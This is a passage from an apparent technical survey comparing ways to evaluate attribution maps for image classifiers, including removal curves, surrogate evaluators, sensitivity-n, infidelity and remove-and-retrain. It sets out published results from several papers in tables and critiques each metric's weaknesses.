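$$g_c(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f_c(x)\mid x_S]$$

For example, the visible patches might show a wheel. If the original network gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.9 for two thirds of the photographs with such a wheel and 0.3 for the rest, a perfectly trained evaluator outputs 0.7.

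This expected output is the $v(S)$ that resampling and mean masking approximate. Unlike them, the evaluator learns from the data which patches tend to occur together, so maps that attribute importance to correlated features score better, as they do with imputation. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, consider this an advantage because the attributions reflect the information in each feature rather than how the network uses it in its computation. Someone who wants to know which pixels the original network uses might disagree.

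The choice of random masks also matters. Jethani and colleagues made every set of patches equally likely. With 196 patches, nearly all of these sets contain between 77 and 119 patches, just as 196 coin tosses nearly always give that many heads. If that description is exact, their evaluator had almost no training on nearly empty or nearly complete images, although the scoring curves include both. Covert and colleagues first drew the number of visible patches, with every number equally likely, and then chose the patches, so their training covered all levels of masking.

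### Inclusion and exclusion areas

FastSHAP is also the name of an attribution method. Jethani and colleagues trained an explainer network to output Shapley values for all patches in one pass. The training penalises the explainer when its values for a random set of patches don't add up to the change in output that those patches produce. A later section covers the least-squares result behind this penalty. The outputs for masked images come from a surrogate, a network trained in almost the same way as the evaluator. After training, FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in under three seconds, while KernelSHAP took 18 hours.

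To score the maps, Jethani and colleagues took 1,000 images and recorded the original ResNet-50's top class for each. They then revealed patches to the evaluator, most important first, and measured how often its top class matched the ResNet-50's. The area under the resulting curve is the inclusion area, and higher is better. They calculated the exclusion area by hiding the patches in the same order, so a lower value is better. Both areas closely resemble KAM and RAM, but accuracy here means agreement with the original network rather than with the correct label. For gradient-based maps, they summed the values within each of the 196 patches.

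These are their results on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes:

| Method | Exclusion (low is good) | Inclusion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| KernelSHAP-S | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| IG | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Grad-CAM nearly ties FastSHAP on exclusion, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. When Jethani and colleagues replaced accuracy with the log-odds of the predicted class, $\log(p/(1-p))$, Grad-CAM did slightly better than FastSHAP (7.77 against 7.98), again with overlapping intervals. But on inclusion, it trails FastSHAP by 0.05.

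KernelSHAP-S is KernelSHAP run on the surrogate, whereas plain KernelSHAP uses the original network and sets hidden patches to zero. KernelSHAP-S leads on inclusion but is well behind FastSHAP on exclusion. Both methods estimate the Shapley values of a surrogate, so their maps would be the same without estimation error. Estimation error alone can apparently shift exclusion by 0.10 and inclusion by 0.03. Grad-CAM's deficit of 0.05 on inclusion is not much larger than that 0.03, so it is weak evidence that Shapley values are a better definition of importance.

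Jethani and colleagues did not include a random map. A random order should give equal inclusion and exclusion areas, for the same reason that KAM and RAM agree for a random map. SmoothGrad's areas are nearly equal, at 0.73 and 0.72. If a random map would also score about 0.73, then several methods are hardly better than chance on inclusion, and the methods differ mainly on exclusion. Jethani and colleagues call FastSHAP the most versatile method because it does well on both areas, though the bicycle example showed that even a perfect map may be unable to do so.

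### ViT Shapley and the faithfulness score

Covert and colleagues extended the approach to vision transformers with another explainer network, ViT Shapley. A transformer's layers combine patches using weights called attention, so setting the attention to a patch to zero removes it from the computation without the need for a replacement. Covert and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on images masked in this way and used it to score the maps. They calculated insertion and deletion from the probability of the correct class, averaged over 1,000 images.

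They also used a score called faithfulness, which depends on the size of the attributions as well as their order. For each image, they removed 1,000 random sets of patches, of all sizes, and calculated the correlation between the total attribution of each set and the resulting drop in probability. The last two columns of this table repeat the tests for the nine Imagenette classes that are not the correct one:

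| Method | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Faithfulness (high is good) | Insertion, other classes | Faithfulness, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.711 | 0.093 | 0.672 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.704 | 0.023 | −0.681 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.140 | 0.013 | −0.017 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.705 | 0.004 | −0.680 |
| IG | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.403 | 0.008 | 0.294 |
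| Input gradient | 0.950 | 0.808 | 0.703 | 0.006 | −0.682 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.947 | 0.942 | 0.703 | 0.006 | −0.683 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.680 | 0.021 | −0.672 |
| Random map | 0.951 | 0.951 | – | 0.005 | – |

For the correct class, SmoothGrad scores 0.703 on faithfulness, close to the best, but does not beat a random map on insertion. IG beats the random map on insertion, with a score of 0.967, but scores only 0.403 on faithfulness.

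The signs of the attributions probably explain this. Covert and colleagues took absolute values for the input gradient and SmoothGrad but kept the signs for IG. If every value in a map is positive, larger sets of patches have larger totals, and removing more patches usually lowers the probability more. The two quantities therefore correlate almost regardless of which patches the map favours. In this test, the number of removed patches has a standard deviation of about 57. For a map whose values have a standard deviation equal to their mean, the choice of patches adds a standard deviation equivalent to at most about seven patches. A map that gave every patch the same value should therefore score about 0.70, as the input gradient, SmoothGrad, LRP and RISE do. Sensitivity-n, covered in the next section, avoids this problem by comparing only sets of the same size.

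SmoothGrad's poor insertion score also depends on the implementation. The version in the table uses gradients with respect to patch embeddings, the vectors into which the transformer converts the patches. Covert and colleagues also tried gradients with respect to pixels, which scored 0.960 on insertion and 0.779 on deletion, as good as LRP on deletion. The pixel version orders the patches far better, yet its faithfulness score was the same, 0.703.

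### Maps for the other classes

The ranking changes considerably when the other classes are explained. LRP clearly beats the random map on the correct class but is no better than random on insertion for the others. Grad-CAM rises from last place on insertion to third. Absent classes have tiny probabilities, so all the insertion areas are small, but ViT Shapley's 0.093 is four times the next best.

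Covert and colleagues explain that most methods produce similar maps for every class. A map that marks the dog in a photograph explains the "dog" score well but is misleading for another class's score, because removing the dog makes the other class more probable. Consistent with this account, methods with faithfulness scores of about 0.70 for the correct class score about −0.68 for the others, since removing more patches tends to raise the probability of those classes. The similar size and opposite sign of these scores are further evidence that the methods' high faithfulness for the correct class came mostly from the number of patches removed.

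### Four ways of evaluating removal

Covert and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on how they evaluated removal. They removed patches in each map's order and measured accuracy on Imagenette in four ways:

1. The fine-tuned classifier handles the masked images.
2. A separate evaluator handles them. It learns from masked images with their correct labels and has no connection to the original network.
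3. A new network learns from images masked according to the map under test. This follows ROAR, a retraining protocol that a later section describes.
4. A new network learns from the same masked images but without positional embeddings, the vectors that mark where each patch belongs in the image.

Removing ViT Shapley's top patches lowered accuracy fastest with the fine-tuned classifier and the separate evaluator, but several other methods overtook it with ordinary retraining. Covert and colleagues think the likely cause is information in the mask itself. If a map marks a parachute precisely, removing those patches leaves a parachute-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise. Accuracy then stays high, so the map gets a worse score because it was precise.

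Their procedure made such leaks easy because the maps explained the correct class, so each mask depended on the label that the new network had to predict. ViT Shapley's maps also seem to vary more between classes than those of other methods, so its masks may reveal more about the label.

Without positional embeddings, the new network can't detect the shape of a hole. ViT Shapley then lowered accuracy fastest again, at least for small numbers of removed patches. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the network also can't tell how the remaining patches are arranged. When Covert and colleagues inserted patches instead of removing them, ViT Shapley came first in all four versions.

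### Opposite results on CIFAR-10

Two papers that use the same exclusion score report conflicting results for Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. *CoRTX* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an explainer network and compared it with many of the methods that Jethani and colleagues had tested. The network first learns to represent images with similar explanations in similar ways, then learns to output attributions from Shapley values for only 5 per cent of its training images.

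The table gives exclusion areas, where low is good. The ResNet-50 results are from Jethani and colleagues and the ResNet-18 results from Chuang and colleagues:

| Method | ResNet-50, scored with evaluator | ResNet-18, scored with original network | ResNet-18, scored with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRTX | – | 0.373 | 0.372 |
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.420 | 0.386 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.64 | 0.395 | 0.406 |
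| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.471 | 0.480 |
| IG | 0.55 | 0.559 | 0.581 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.563 | 0.573 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.65 | 0.554 | 0.573 |

Grad-CAM beats KernelSHAP by 0.12 in the ResNet-50 results but loses by 0.17 on ResNet-18 with the original network. Most of the reversal comes from KernelSHAP, whose area is about 0.25 lower on ResNet-18, while Grad-CAM's is 0.04 higher. On inclusion, KernelSHAP is ahead in both papers (0.78 to 0.76 and 0.769 to 0.741).

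The evaluator alone can't explain the reversal, because Grad-CAM also loses when Chuang and colleagues score maps with a surrogate trained on masked images. Patch size is also an unlikely cause, because the two studies used patches of similar size. Jethani and colleagues enlarged the images from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224, so each of their patches covers about 2.3 by 2.3 original pixels, while Chuang and colleagues used patches of 2 by 2 pixels. KernelSHAP-S scored 0.54 on ResNet-50, still behind Grad-CAM, even though it replaces KernelSHAP's zeroed patches with a surrogate, a change that might improve the maps.

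The remaining possible causes of the reversal are the networks and the settings. Jethani and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, while Chuang and colleagues trained the smaller ResNet-18 from scratch. Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with default settings, whereas Chuang and colleagues searched for settings that made the competing methods perform well. SmoothGrad's area is also much lower on ResNet-18, so the cause may not be specific to Shapley values. Neither paper varied these factors one at a time, so the cause is unknown.

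### Classifiers that add up their own attributions

A separate evaluator is unnecessary if the classifier itself learns from masked images. Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, designed such a classifier, ViaSHAP. It computes an attribution $\phi_i(x)$ for each feature and adds the attributions up to get the class score $V(x)$. Besides the usual classification error, its training minimises

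$$\Big(V(x_S) - V(0) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\Big)^2$$

for random sets of features $S$, where $V(0)$ is the score with everything hidden. Alkhatib and colleagues prove that when training minimises this penalty perfectly, the attributions are the exact Shapley values of the classifier's own output.

A test on CIFAR-10 measured accuracy after keeping or removing the top half of the features. With a ResNet-50 version of ViaSHAP, removing them gave a score of 0.554 when the classifier's own attributions ranked the features and 0.778 when FastSHAP's maps of the same classifier did. The lower score is better because removing important features should reduce accuracy. Keeping the top half gave 0.997 and 0.978, where higher is better. ViaSHAP's attributions also did better than FastSHAP's with two other architectures.

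FastSHAP was the only competitor, so these results don't show how the method compares with gradient-based ones. They also may not carry over to ordinary classifiers, because the penalty pushes the classifier during training towards a form that is unusually easy to explain. The penalty reaches zero only if the score of every masked image is the sum of its visible features' attributions, which means that features never interact.

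*BONES* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2024) presents a software library that collects several Shapley estimators and draws inclusion and exclusion curves. For images, the library offers DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP, FastSHAP and ViT Shapley, but not Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. The paper's curves for Imagenette favour FastSHAP, but it doesn't give the areas under them as numbers. The library makes such comparisons easier to repeat. The paper describes the curves in terms of the model's prediction score and doesn't mention an evaluator, so users should check which network handles the masked images.

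### Does the evaluator favour Shapley methods?

The evaluator is a different network from the one the maps are meant to explain. Training makes its outputs resemble the original network's, but it may rely on different patches to produce them, so an accurate map of the original network could get a poor score. In the approach's defence, the original network's behaviour on half-grey pictures may also be a poor guide to how it handles whole photographs.

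To avoid using a second network, Covert and colleagues trained a classifier with random masking from the start, then explained and scored that same classifier. ViT Shapley still had the best deletion score at 0.736 (lower is better), followed by RISE at 0.793 and LRP at 0.806, while a random map scored 0.957. This answers the objection for classifiers trained with masking, but not for the ordinary ones most people want to explain.

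A more serious concern is that researchers train the evaluator much as they train the Shapley explainers. In FastSHAP, the explainer's surrogate and the evaluator used for scoring have the same training objective and differ mainly in how often each mask appears. In the main ViT Shapley experiments, a single fine-tuned classifier was both the surrogate and the evaluator. This put RISE and leave-one-out at a disadvantage, because they computed their maps by setting pixels to zero, while the test removed patches through the attention weights.

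There is some evidence that this similarity affects the scores. In Jethani and colleagues' results, running KernelSHAP on a surrogate improved all four of its areas, two on each dataset, although more realistic masking might have improved its maps on any test. When Chuang and colleagues scored maps with a surrogate instead of the original network, FastSHAP's exclusion area improved from 0.420 to 0.386, CoRTX's hardly changed, and those of the other six methods got slightly worse. FastSHAP moved ahead of KernelSHAP as a result. These changes are small, however, and the reported uncertainty on each area is between 0.01 and 0.02.

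The similarity is unlikely to be the only reason Shapley methods do well. In the same experiments, CoRTX, FastSHAP and KernelSHAP beat every gradient-based method on exclusion by about 0.05 or more, even when the original network did the scoring. Scoring with an evaluator also does not guarantee them a clear win, since Grad-CAM nearly tied FastSHAP on Imagenette.

Covert and colleagues also compared ViT Shapley with KernelSHAP run to convergence on 100 images. KernelSHAP did slightly better on insertion (0.990 against 0.985) and much better on deletion (0.589 against 0.691). The more accurate Shapley values scored better, so the test is useful for comparing methods that estimate Shapley values. It is less informative about Grad-CAM or IG, which are not designed to estimate the average effect of removing patches from a masked image.

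## The gradient-derived view: test whether the map predicts changes in the output

The values that Integrated Gradients assigns add up to the difference between the network's score for the image and its score for the baseline, though they may not estimate the average effect of removing patches. Researchers who work on gradient methods tend to read every attribution as a prediction of how much the output will change. If that reading is right, a test should check the values themselves and not only their order.

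Suppose a map explains the logit for "dog" and gives the head an attribution of 3 and the tail 1. A gradient-derived score tests whether hiding the head lowers the logit by about 3, hiding the tail lowers it by about 1, and hiding both lowers it by about 4, while a removal curve tests only whether the map ranks the head and tail in the right order.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues turned this idea into a property called sensitivity-n. A map has the property if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features,

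$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})$$

where $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image with the features in $S$ set to zero. When $n$ is the total number of features, only one set is possible, and the property becomes completeness with a baseline of zero. IG therefore has the property at that end of the scale. Leave-one-out has it at the other end, $n = 1$, by definition. (The name is confusing, because Sundararajan and colleagues use "sensitivity" for a different requirement: if the input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature must get a non-zero attribution.)

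No map can have the property for every $n$ if features interact. The earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, shows why:

| Variables set to zero | Actual drop | IG predicts | Shapley values predict | Leave-one-out predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both attributions must be 1 to get the first two rows right, but they must add up to 1 to get the third row right. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied, including IG, Input×Gradient and leave-one-out, have the property for every $n$ only when the network behaves linearly, and in that case the methods all give the same map.

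They therefore measured how close each method comes. For each image and each $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features and calculated the correlation between the summed attributions and the drops in the output. They averaged the correlations over 1,000 inputs and repeated this for $n$ from one feature to about 80 per cent of the features. Each correlation uses only sets of the same size, which avoids the problem with the faithfulness score in the ViT Shapley experiments.

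Leave-one-out had the highest correlation at the smallest $n$, but its correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew. The gradient-based methods better captured the joint effect of many features. On Inception V3, a large ImageNet network, they were poor at predicting even whether a set of pixels would raise or lower the score. On a shallow network that classifies film reviews, all methods agreed and correlated almost perfectly for almost every $n$, which suggests that the network simply adds up the contributions of the words.

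A high correlation is a weaker requirement than the property it stands in for. Multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. So does adding the same constant to every pixel's attribution, because each set contains $n$ pixels and every sum shifts by the same amount. A map can therefore score perfectly even if its values are far too large. Faithfulness correlation, a score found in several evaluation libraries, is essentially the same calculation at a single set size and has the same limitation. A later section covers 2026 results in which it hardly separates the methods.

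### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error, so the size of the values counts. They also allowed any random change to the image instead of only setting pixels to zero. If $I$ is the amount subtracted from each pixel, the infidelity of a map is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\Big(\sum_i I_i\,\phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

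The sum is the change that the map predicts, the difference of scores is the actual change, and a lower average error is better.

Multiplying $\phi_i by a change in the pixel makes sense for a gradient, which is a rate, but not for IG or Shapley values, which are already amounts of output. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020), a PyTorch library of attribution methods, replaces the pixel change with 1 for each pixel set to its baseline and 0 for each pixel left alone. The predicted change in output is then the sum of the attributions of the pixels set to baseline, as in sensitivity-n.

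Maps of rates and maps of amounts can rank features differently, as in the example of the two investments, so Yeh and colleagues say researchers should compare only maps of the same kind.

In the $\min(x_1, x_2)$ example, if the three removals in the table are equally likely, IG has an infidelity of 1/3, Shapley values 1/6 and leave-one-out 1/3. The ranking depends on the choice of perturbation. If the test only ever removed $x_1$ or both variables, IG would score a perfect 0 and Shapley values 1/8, so the lower score in the first test does not make Shapley values the better description of the function. A later section works out which map minimises infidelity for each choice of perturbation.

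### The scaling factor

Some methods produce maps whose overall size is arbitrary, so Yeh and colleagues multiplied each map by the factor that suits it best before computing the error. If $a$ is the predicted change and $b$ the actual one, that factor is $\mathbb{E}[ab]/\mathbb{E}[a^2]$, and the infidelity becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[b^2] - \frac{\mathbb{E}[ab]^2}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}$$

This optional step can change the ranking. In the example, scaling turns both the Shapley and the leave-one-out map into (⅔, ⅔), with an infidelity of 1/9, while IG's infidelity stays at 1/3. The scaling factor can also be negative, so a map with every sign reversed scores as well as the original.

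The first term, $\mathbb{E}[b^2]$, is the infidelity of a map of zeros. It depends only on how much the network's output changes, so infidelity scores for different networks are not comparable. Yeh and colleagues report that adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, cut the infidelity of Input×Gradient on MNIST from 2.42 to 0.36. They conclude that it makes gradient maps more faithful. But infidelity also fell for all the other methods, as expected if the retrained network's output changed less.

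### Noise and squares

Yeh and colleagues introduced two perturbations. The first replaces the whole image with the baseline plus Gaussian noise, so that a map doesn't depend too heavily on one exact baseline. This changes the image drastically. Later users often add faint Gaussian noise to the image itself instead, which is a very different test.

The second perturbation removes a randomly placed square. They argue that scattered missing pixels cost the network little information, because the surrounding pixels reveal what was there. The squares were up to 10 pixels wide on MNIST, up to 15 on CIFAR-10 and between 10 and 30 on ImageNet. These are the infidelities for square removal, averaged over 50 images, where low is good:

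| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Input×Gradient, smoothed | 1.89 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
| IG | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| IG, smoothed | 1.72 | 15.90 | 0.23 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | – |
| Map fitted to square removal | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

The last row has the best score by construction. Of the others, KernelSHAP scores much better than the gradient-based methods where Yeh and colleagues could run it, so a gradient-derived score does not automatically favour gradient-based methods. On CIFAR-10, Input×Gradient and IG score almost the same, at about 16. Because of the scaling, no map can score worse than a map of zeros. Both methods may be close to that limit and so predict almost nothing about the effect of removing a square.

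Yeh and colleagues also checked infidelity against human judgement. They made images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one network that relied on the picture and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen people saw maps from four methods and guessed which half the network used. They were right 88 per cent of the time with a map fitted to minimise infidelity, 53 per cent with IG, 50 per cent with SmoothGrad and 47 per cent with the input gradient. Across the four methods, lower infidelity always went with higher accuracy.

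But that agreement rests on a single method. Each person judged each method twice, so the percentages correspond to 28, 17, 16 and 15 correct answers out of 32, and the last three are no better than guessing. The fitted map also had an unusual advantage, because the perturbation used to fit it removed exactly half the picture at a time.

### Max-sensitivity

An attribution map that changes completely when the image changes imperceptibly is hard to trust. Yeh and colleagues measure this with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map within a small distance $r$ of the image:

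$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|$$

Yeh and colleagues estimated max-sensitivity from 50 random points near each image. A low value is good, but a method that returns the same map for every image scores a perfect zero, whatever the map shows, because $\phi(y)$ and $\phi(x)$ are identical. Max-sensitivity therefore doesn't measure faithfulness on its own, as they point out, and they use it together with infidelity.

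They also argue that moderate smoothing can improve both. Their example is a function of two variables that climbs like a staircase, so that at any point only one variable has an effect. At the point (20, 11.9), the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that the second variable is irrelevant. At (20, 12.1), the gradient is (0, 1). Raising the second variable from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the output by 2, although the gradient at the starting point predicts no change. Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which barely varies from point to point and correctly predicts the increase.

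The MNIST results fit this account. With the noisy baseline as the perturbation, smoothing the input gradient lowered its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

Published values of max-sensitivity are hard to compare because the definitions differ. Yeh and colleagues first scale every map to length 1, while Kokhlikyan and colleagues divide the change in the map by the length of the original map. Some later work also divides by the size of the change to the image.

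### EvalAttAI: add the map to the image

In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) test a map by repeatedly adding 0.1 times the map to the image and recording the network's accuracy each time. The pixels with the largest attributions change most. If those pixels matter to the network, accuracy should fall quickly, so a low area under the accuracy curve is good. The method removes no pixels, which they consider its main advantage over insertion and deletion.

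The study tested whether networks that resist noise are easier to explain. It compared an ordinary ResNet-18, one trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of single values. The images came from CIFAR-10 and three medical collections (colon tissue, skin, and blood cells). The study tested six attribution methods and a map of random noise.

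The table gives the rankings for the ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | EvalAttAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Input gradient | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Input×Gradient | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| IG | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
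| Grad-CAM | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The deletion and insertion tests rank the methods in nearly opposite orders. Grad-CAM was the only method worse than random on deletion and the only one better than random on insertion. Nielsen and colleagues attribute this to the unnatural images that both tests create, and conclude that neither test may be reliable. The shape of the maps could also explain much of the reversal, because spread-out maps tend to score better on insertion and sharp maps on deletion.

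EvalAttAI gave more consistent results. SmoothGrad and the input gradient ranked in the top two on all three networks, and they were the only methods that reliably beat the random map across the four collections. Grad-CAM ranked last on all three networks. No type of network was easier to explain across all methods, although the Bayesian network did best with input-gradient maps. Nielsen and colleagues recommend the plain input gradient as the main attribution method.

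The evidence for that recommendation is weaker than the consistency suggests. The gradient is by definition the direction in which a small step changes the output fastest, so a test that steps along the map favors it. The update formula also doesn't scale the maps to a common magnitude, so a method with larger values may alter the image more and gain an advantage unrelated to which pixels it marks. The paper describes the maps both as gradients of a class score and as gradients of the training loss, but adding the first to an image should at first raise the class score, while adding the second should lower it. Finally, Grad-CAM did poorly when applied to the network's first convolutional layer, but people normally apply it to the last one.

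### Information curves

Much recent work on gradients concerns path methods, which keep the basic idea of IG but change the path from the baseline to the image. Blur IG starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Guided IG picks the order in which pixels change so as to avoid steep gradients. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023) extends the path to the network's internal layers.

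Researchers often compare path methods with two curves from the 2019 paper on XRAI, a method that scores regions instead of single pixels. The test begins with a blurred image and restores the sharp pixels, starting with those the map ranks as most important. The horizontal axis shows the partly restored image's information content, estimated from its compressed file size relative to the original's. The accuracy information curve (AIC) plots the network's accuracy against this quantity. The softmax information curve (SIC) plots the class probability as a share of its value for the original image. A larger area under either curve indicates a better map.

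Although popular in the gradient literature, these curves test how a map ranks pixels, as SHAP-style scores do. They closely resemble insertion curves, but the main difference is that the horizontal axis measures information, estimated by compression, instead of the number of pixels. A thousand sharp pixels scattered over a blurred picture compress less well than a thousand in one compact region, so scattered maps use more information for the same number of pixels. This puts them at a disadvantage compared with an ordinary insertion curve.

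### FRInGe: eleven methods under both kinds of test

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) report both removal curves and infidelity for the same maps, so their results show whether the two kinds of test agree. Their method, FRInGe, changes the image step by step so that the network's predicted class probabilities move closer to equal, and adds up the gradients along the way. On ResNet-18 it took 55 seconds per image, compared with 2.9 seconds for IG with 300 steps.

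They compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet networks, using a set of 1,001 photographs and explaining the logit of the network's top class. For insertion and deletion, the replacement was a blurred copy of the photograph. For infidelity, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the image 50 times and compared the predicted and actual changes in the logit. The results for ResNet-18, in order of insertion score, were:

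| Method | Path or average | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur IG | From blurred to sharp | 0.563 | 0.096 | 0.061 |
| FRInGe | Towards equal class probabilities | 0.492 | 0.130 | 0.058 |
| SmoothGrad | Average over noisy copies | 0.477 | 0.122 | 0.057 |
| Guided IG | Avoids steep gradients | 0.448 | 0.147 | 0.077 |
| GeoIG | Shortest path in a geometry set by the network | 0.430 | 0.135 | 3,810 |
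| IG | Straight line | 0.415 | 0.178 | 0.104 |
| MIG | Through images from a generative model | 0.405 | 0.197 | 0.058 |
| GGIG | Line adjusted by following gradients | 0.404 | 0.164 | 0.432 |
| Expected Gradients | Average over baselines from data | 0.398 | 0.165 | 0.063 |
| IG² | Towards a counterfactual image | 0.369 | 0.179 | 0.057 |
| AGI | Along changes that fool the network | 0.347 | 0.212 | 0.057 |

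The infidelity ranking does not match the insertion and deletion rankings. AGI and IG² are the two worst methods on insertion but tie with SmoothGrad for the best infidelity. GeoIG is fourth on deletion and last by far on infidelity. The rank correlation is 0.88 between insertion and deletion, but −0.16 between insertion and infidelity. On the other five networks, the correlation between insertion and infidelity is between −0.14 and 0, so the two rankings are practically unrelated.

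The main reason is probably the size of the maps. For independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the infidelity formula expands to

$$\sigma^2 \sum_i \phi_i^2 \;-\; 2\,\mathbb{E}[ab] \;+\; \mathbb{E}[b^2]$$

The first term grows with the square of the map's values, whether or not they are in the right places. Martino and Tschiatschek use no scaling factor. Dividing every value in GeoIG's maps by 1,000 would not change its removal curves, but it would shrink the first term from about 3,800 to about 0.004. GeoIG's infidelity would then probably be close to that of the best methods.

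The units also don't match. Most of these methods multiply gradients by the distance travelled along the path, so their values are amounts of output, but the test multiplies them by the noise as if they were rates. Under Captum's rule, such maps need the version of the test with ones and zeros. A map with the wrong units and small values predicts almost no change, so its infidelity is close to $\mathbb{E}[b^2]$, the score of a map of zeros. Seven of the eleven methods score between 0.057 and 0.063, so they may be near that level. Including a map of zeros in the comparison would show whether they are.

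Martino and Tschiatschek warn that many of the infidelity intervals overlap, so the ranking is not clear-cut. Overlapping intervals can hide a real difference between methods, however, because some photographs produce large output changes for every method, which widens all the intervals. In a smaller test on 64 images, the intervals for FRInGe and IG overlapped (0.0202 and 0.0306), but FRInGe did better when the two methods were compared image by image.

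The removal curves also have weaknesses. Of these methods, Blur IG scores best on insertion and deletion on all six networks. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest this is partly because the test replaces pixels with blur, much as Blur IG's path does. They also tuned FRInGe's settings on some of the test images, using a mixture of insertion, deletion and infidelity.

The study includes a compromise between the two views called Magnitude Aligned Scoring. It follows the insertion curve but also tracks the restored pixels' share of the map's total absolute attribution. If the top pixels account for 60 per cent of that total but recover only 40 per cent of the class probability, the score for that step drops by the difference. This tests the relative size of the values without depending on their units, though it ignores their signs. FRInGe scored best on the insertion version of this measure on five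 of the six networks, even though Blur IG beat it on ordinary insertion on all of them.

### How large should the perturbation be?

Critics can object that tests with faint noise measure the network's behaviour only very close to the image. The saturating function from earlier, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, is flat at $x = 2$, so a little noise doesn't change its output. The input gradient, which is 0, predicts this perfectly, while the average gradient that IG uses, ½, wrongly predicts a change. But moving $x$ all the way back to the baseline of 0 lowers the output by 1, which IG predicts exactly, whereas the input gradient predicts no change. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on the size of the perturbation.

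When noise hardly changes the output, the test may also fail to distinguish good maps from empty ones. Kokhlikyan and colleagues demonstrate infidelity on six film reviews with noise of 0.03. IG scores 0.00 on all six, but a map of zeros might well have scored the same.

The definition of infidelity allows large changes to an image as well as faint noise. Yeh and colleagues wrote of "significant perturbations" and proposed replacing whole squares or the whole image. But large changes create the same problem as removal curves. The network has to classify images unlike any it was trained on, and accurately predicting its response to them may reveal little about how it classifies photographs. EvalAttAI has this problem too, because repeatedly pushing an image along the network's gradient is a standard way to create adversarial examples.

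Squares of moderate size are a reasonable compromise. On a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph, a square 10 to 30 pixels wide covers 0.2 to 1.8 per cent of the image, enough to hide an eye or an ear and leave the rest intact. Removing a square that small doesn't test what happens when the whole dog is removed. Sensitivity-n is better than a single infidelity score here because it reports a separate result for each number of removed pixels, so a reader can see where leave-one-out stops predicting well and IG starts to predict better.

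## The case for tests independent of both: retraining, single deletions and known answers

The SHAP-style and gradient-derived scores share two weaknesses, and some researchers think either one makes a test unsuitable for comparing attribution methods. First, a test may alter images in the same way as a method it ranks. Blur IG, for example, came first on removal curves that used blur as the replacement. Second, most of these tests give a network images unlike any in its training data.

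Researchers have tried to fix this by training a network on the altered images before testing, or by setting up a task in which they know which parts of the image can matter.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The tester computes an attribution map for every training and test image, then replaces the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of each image's pixels with the average colour. The tester then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Low accuracy counts in the attribution method's favour, because it means the new network could not recover the missing information from the remaining pixels.

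On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent when a random 90 per cent of the pixels were removed, but a new network trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. More than four fifths of the original network's fall therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

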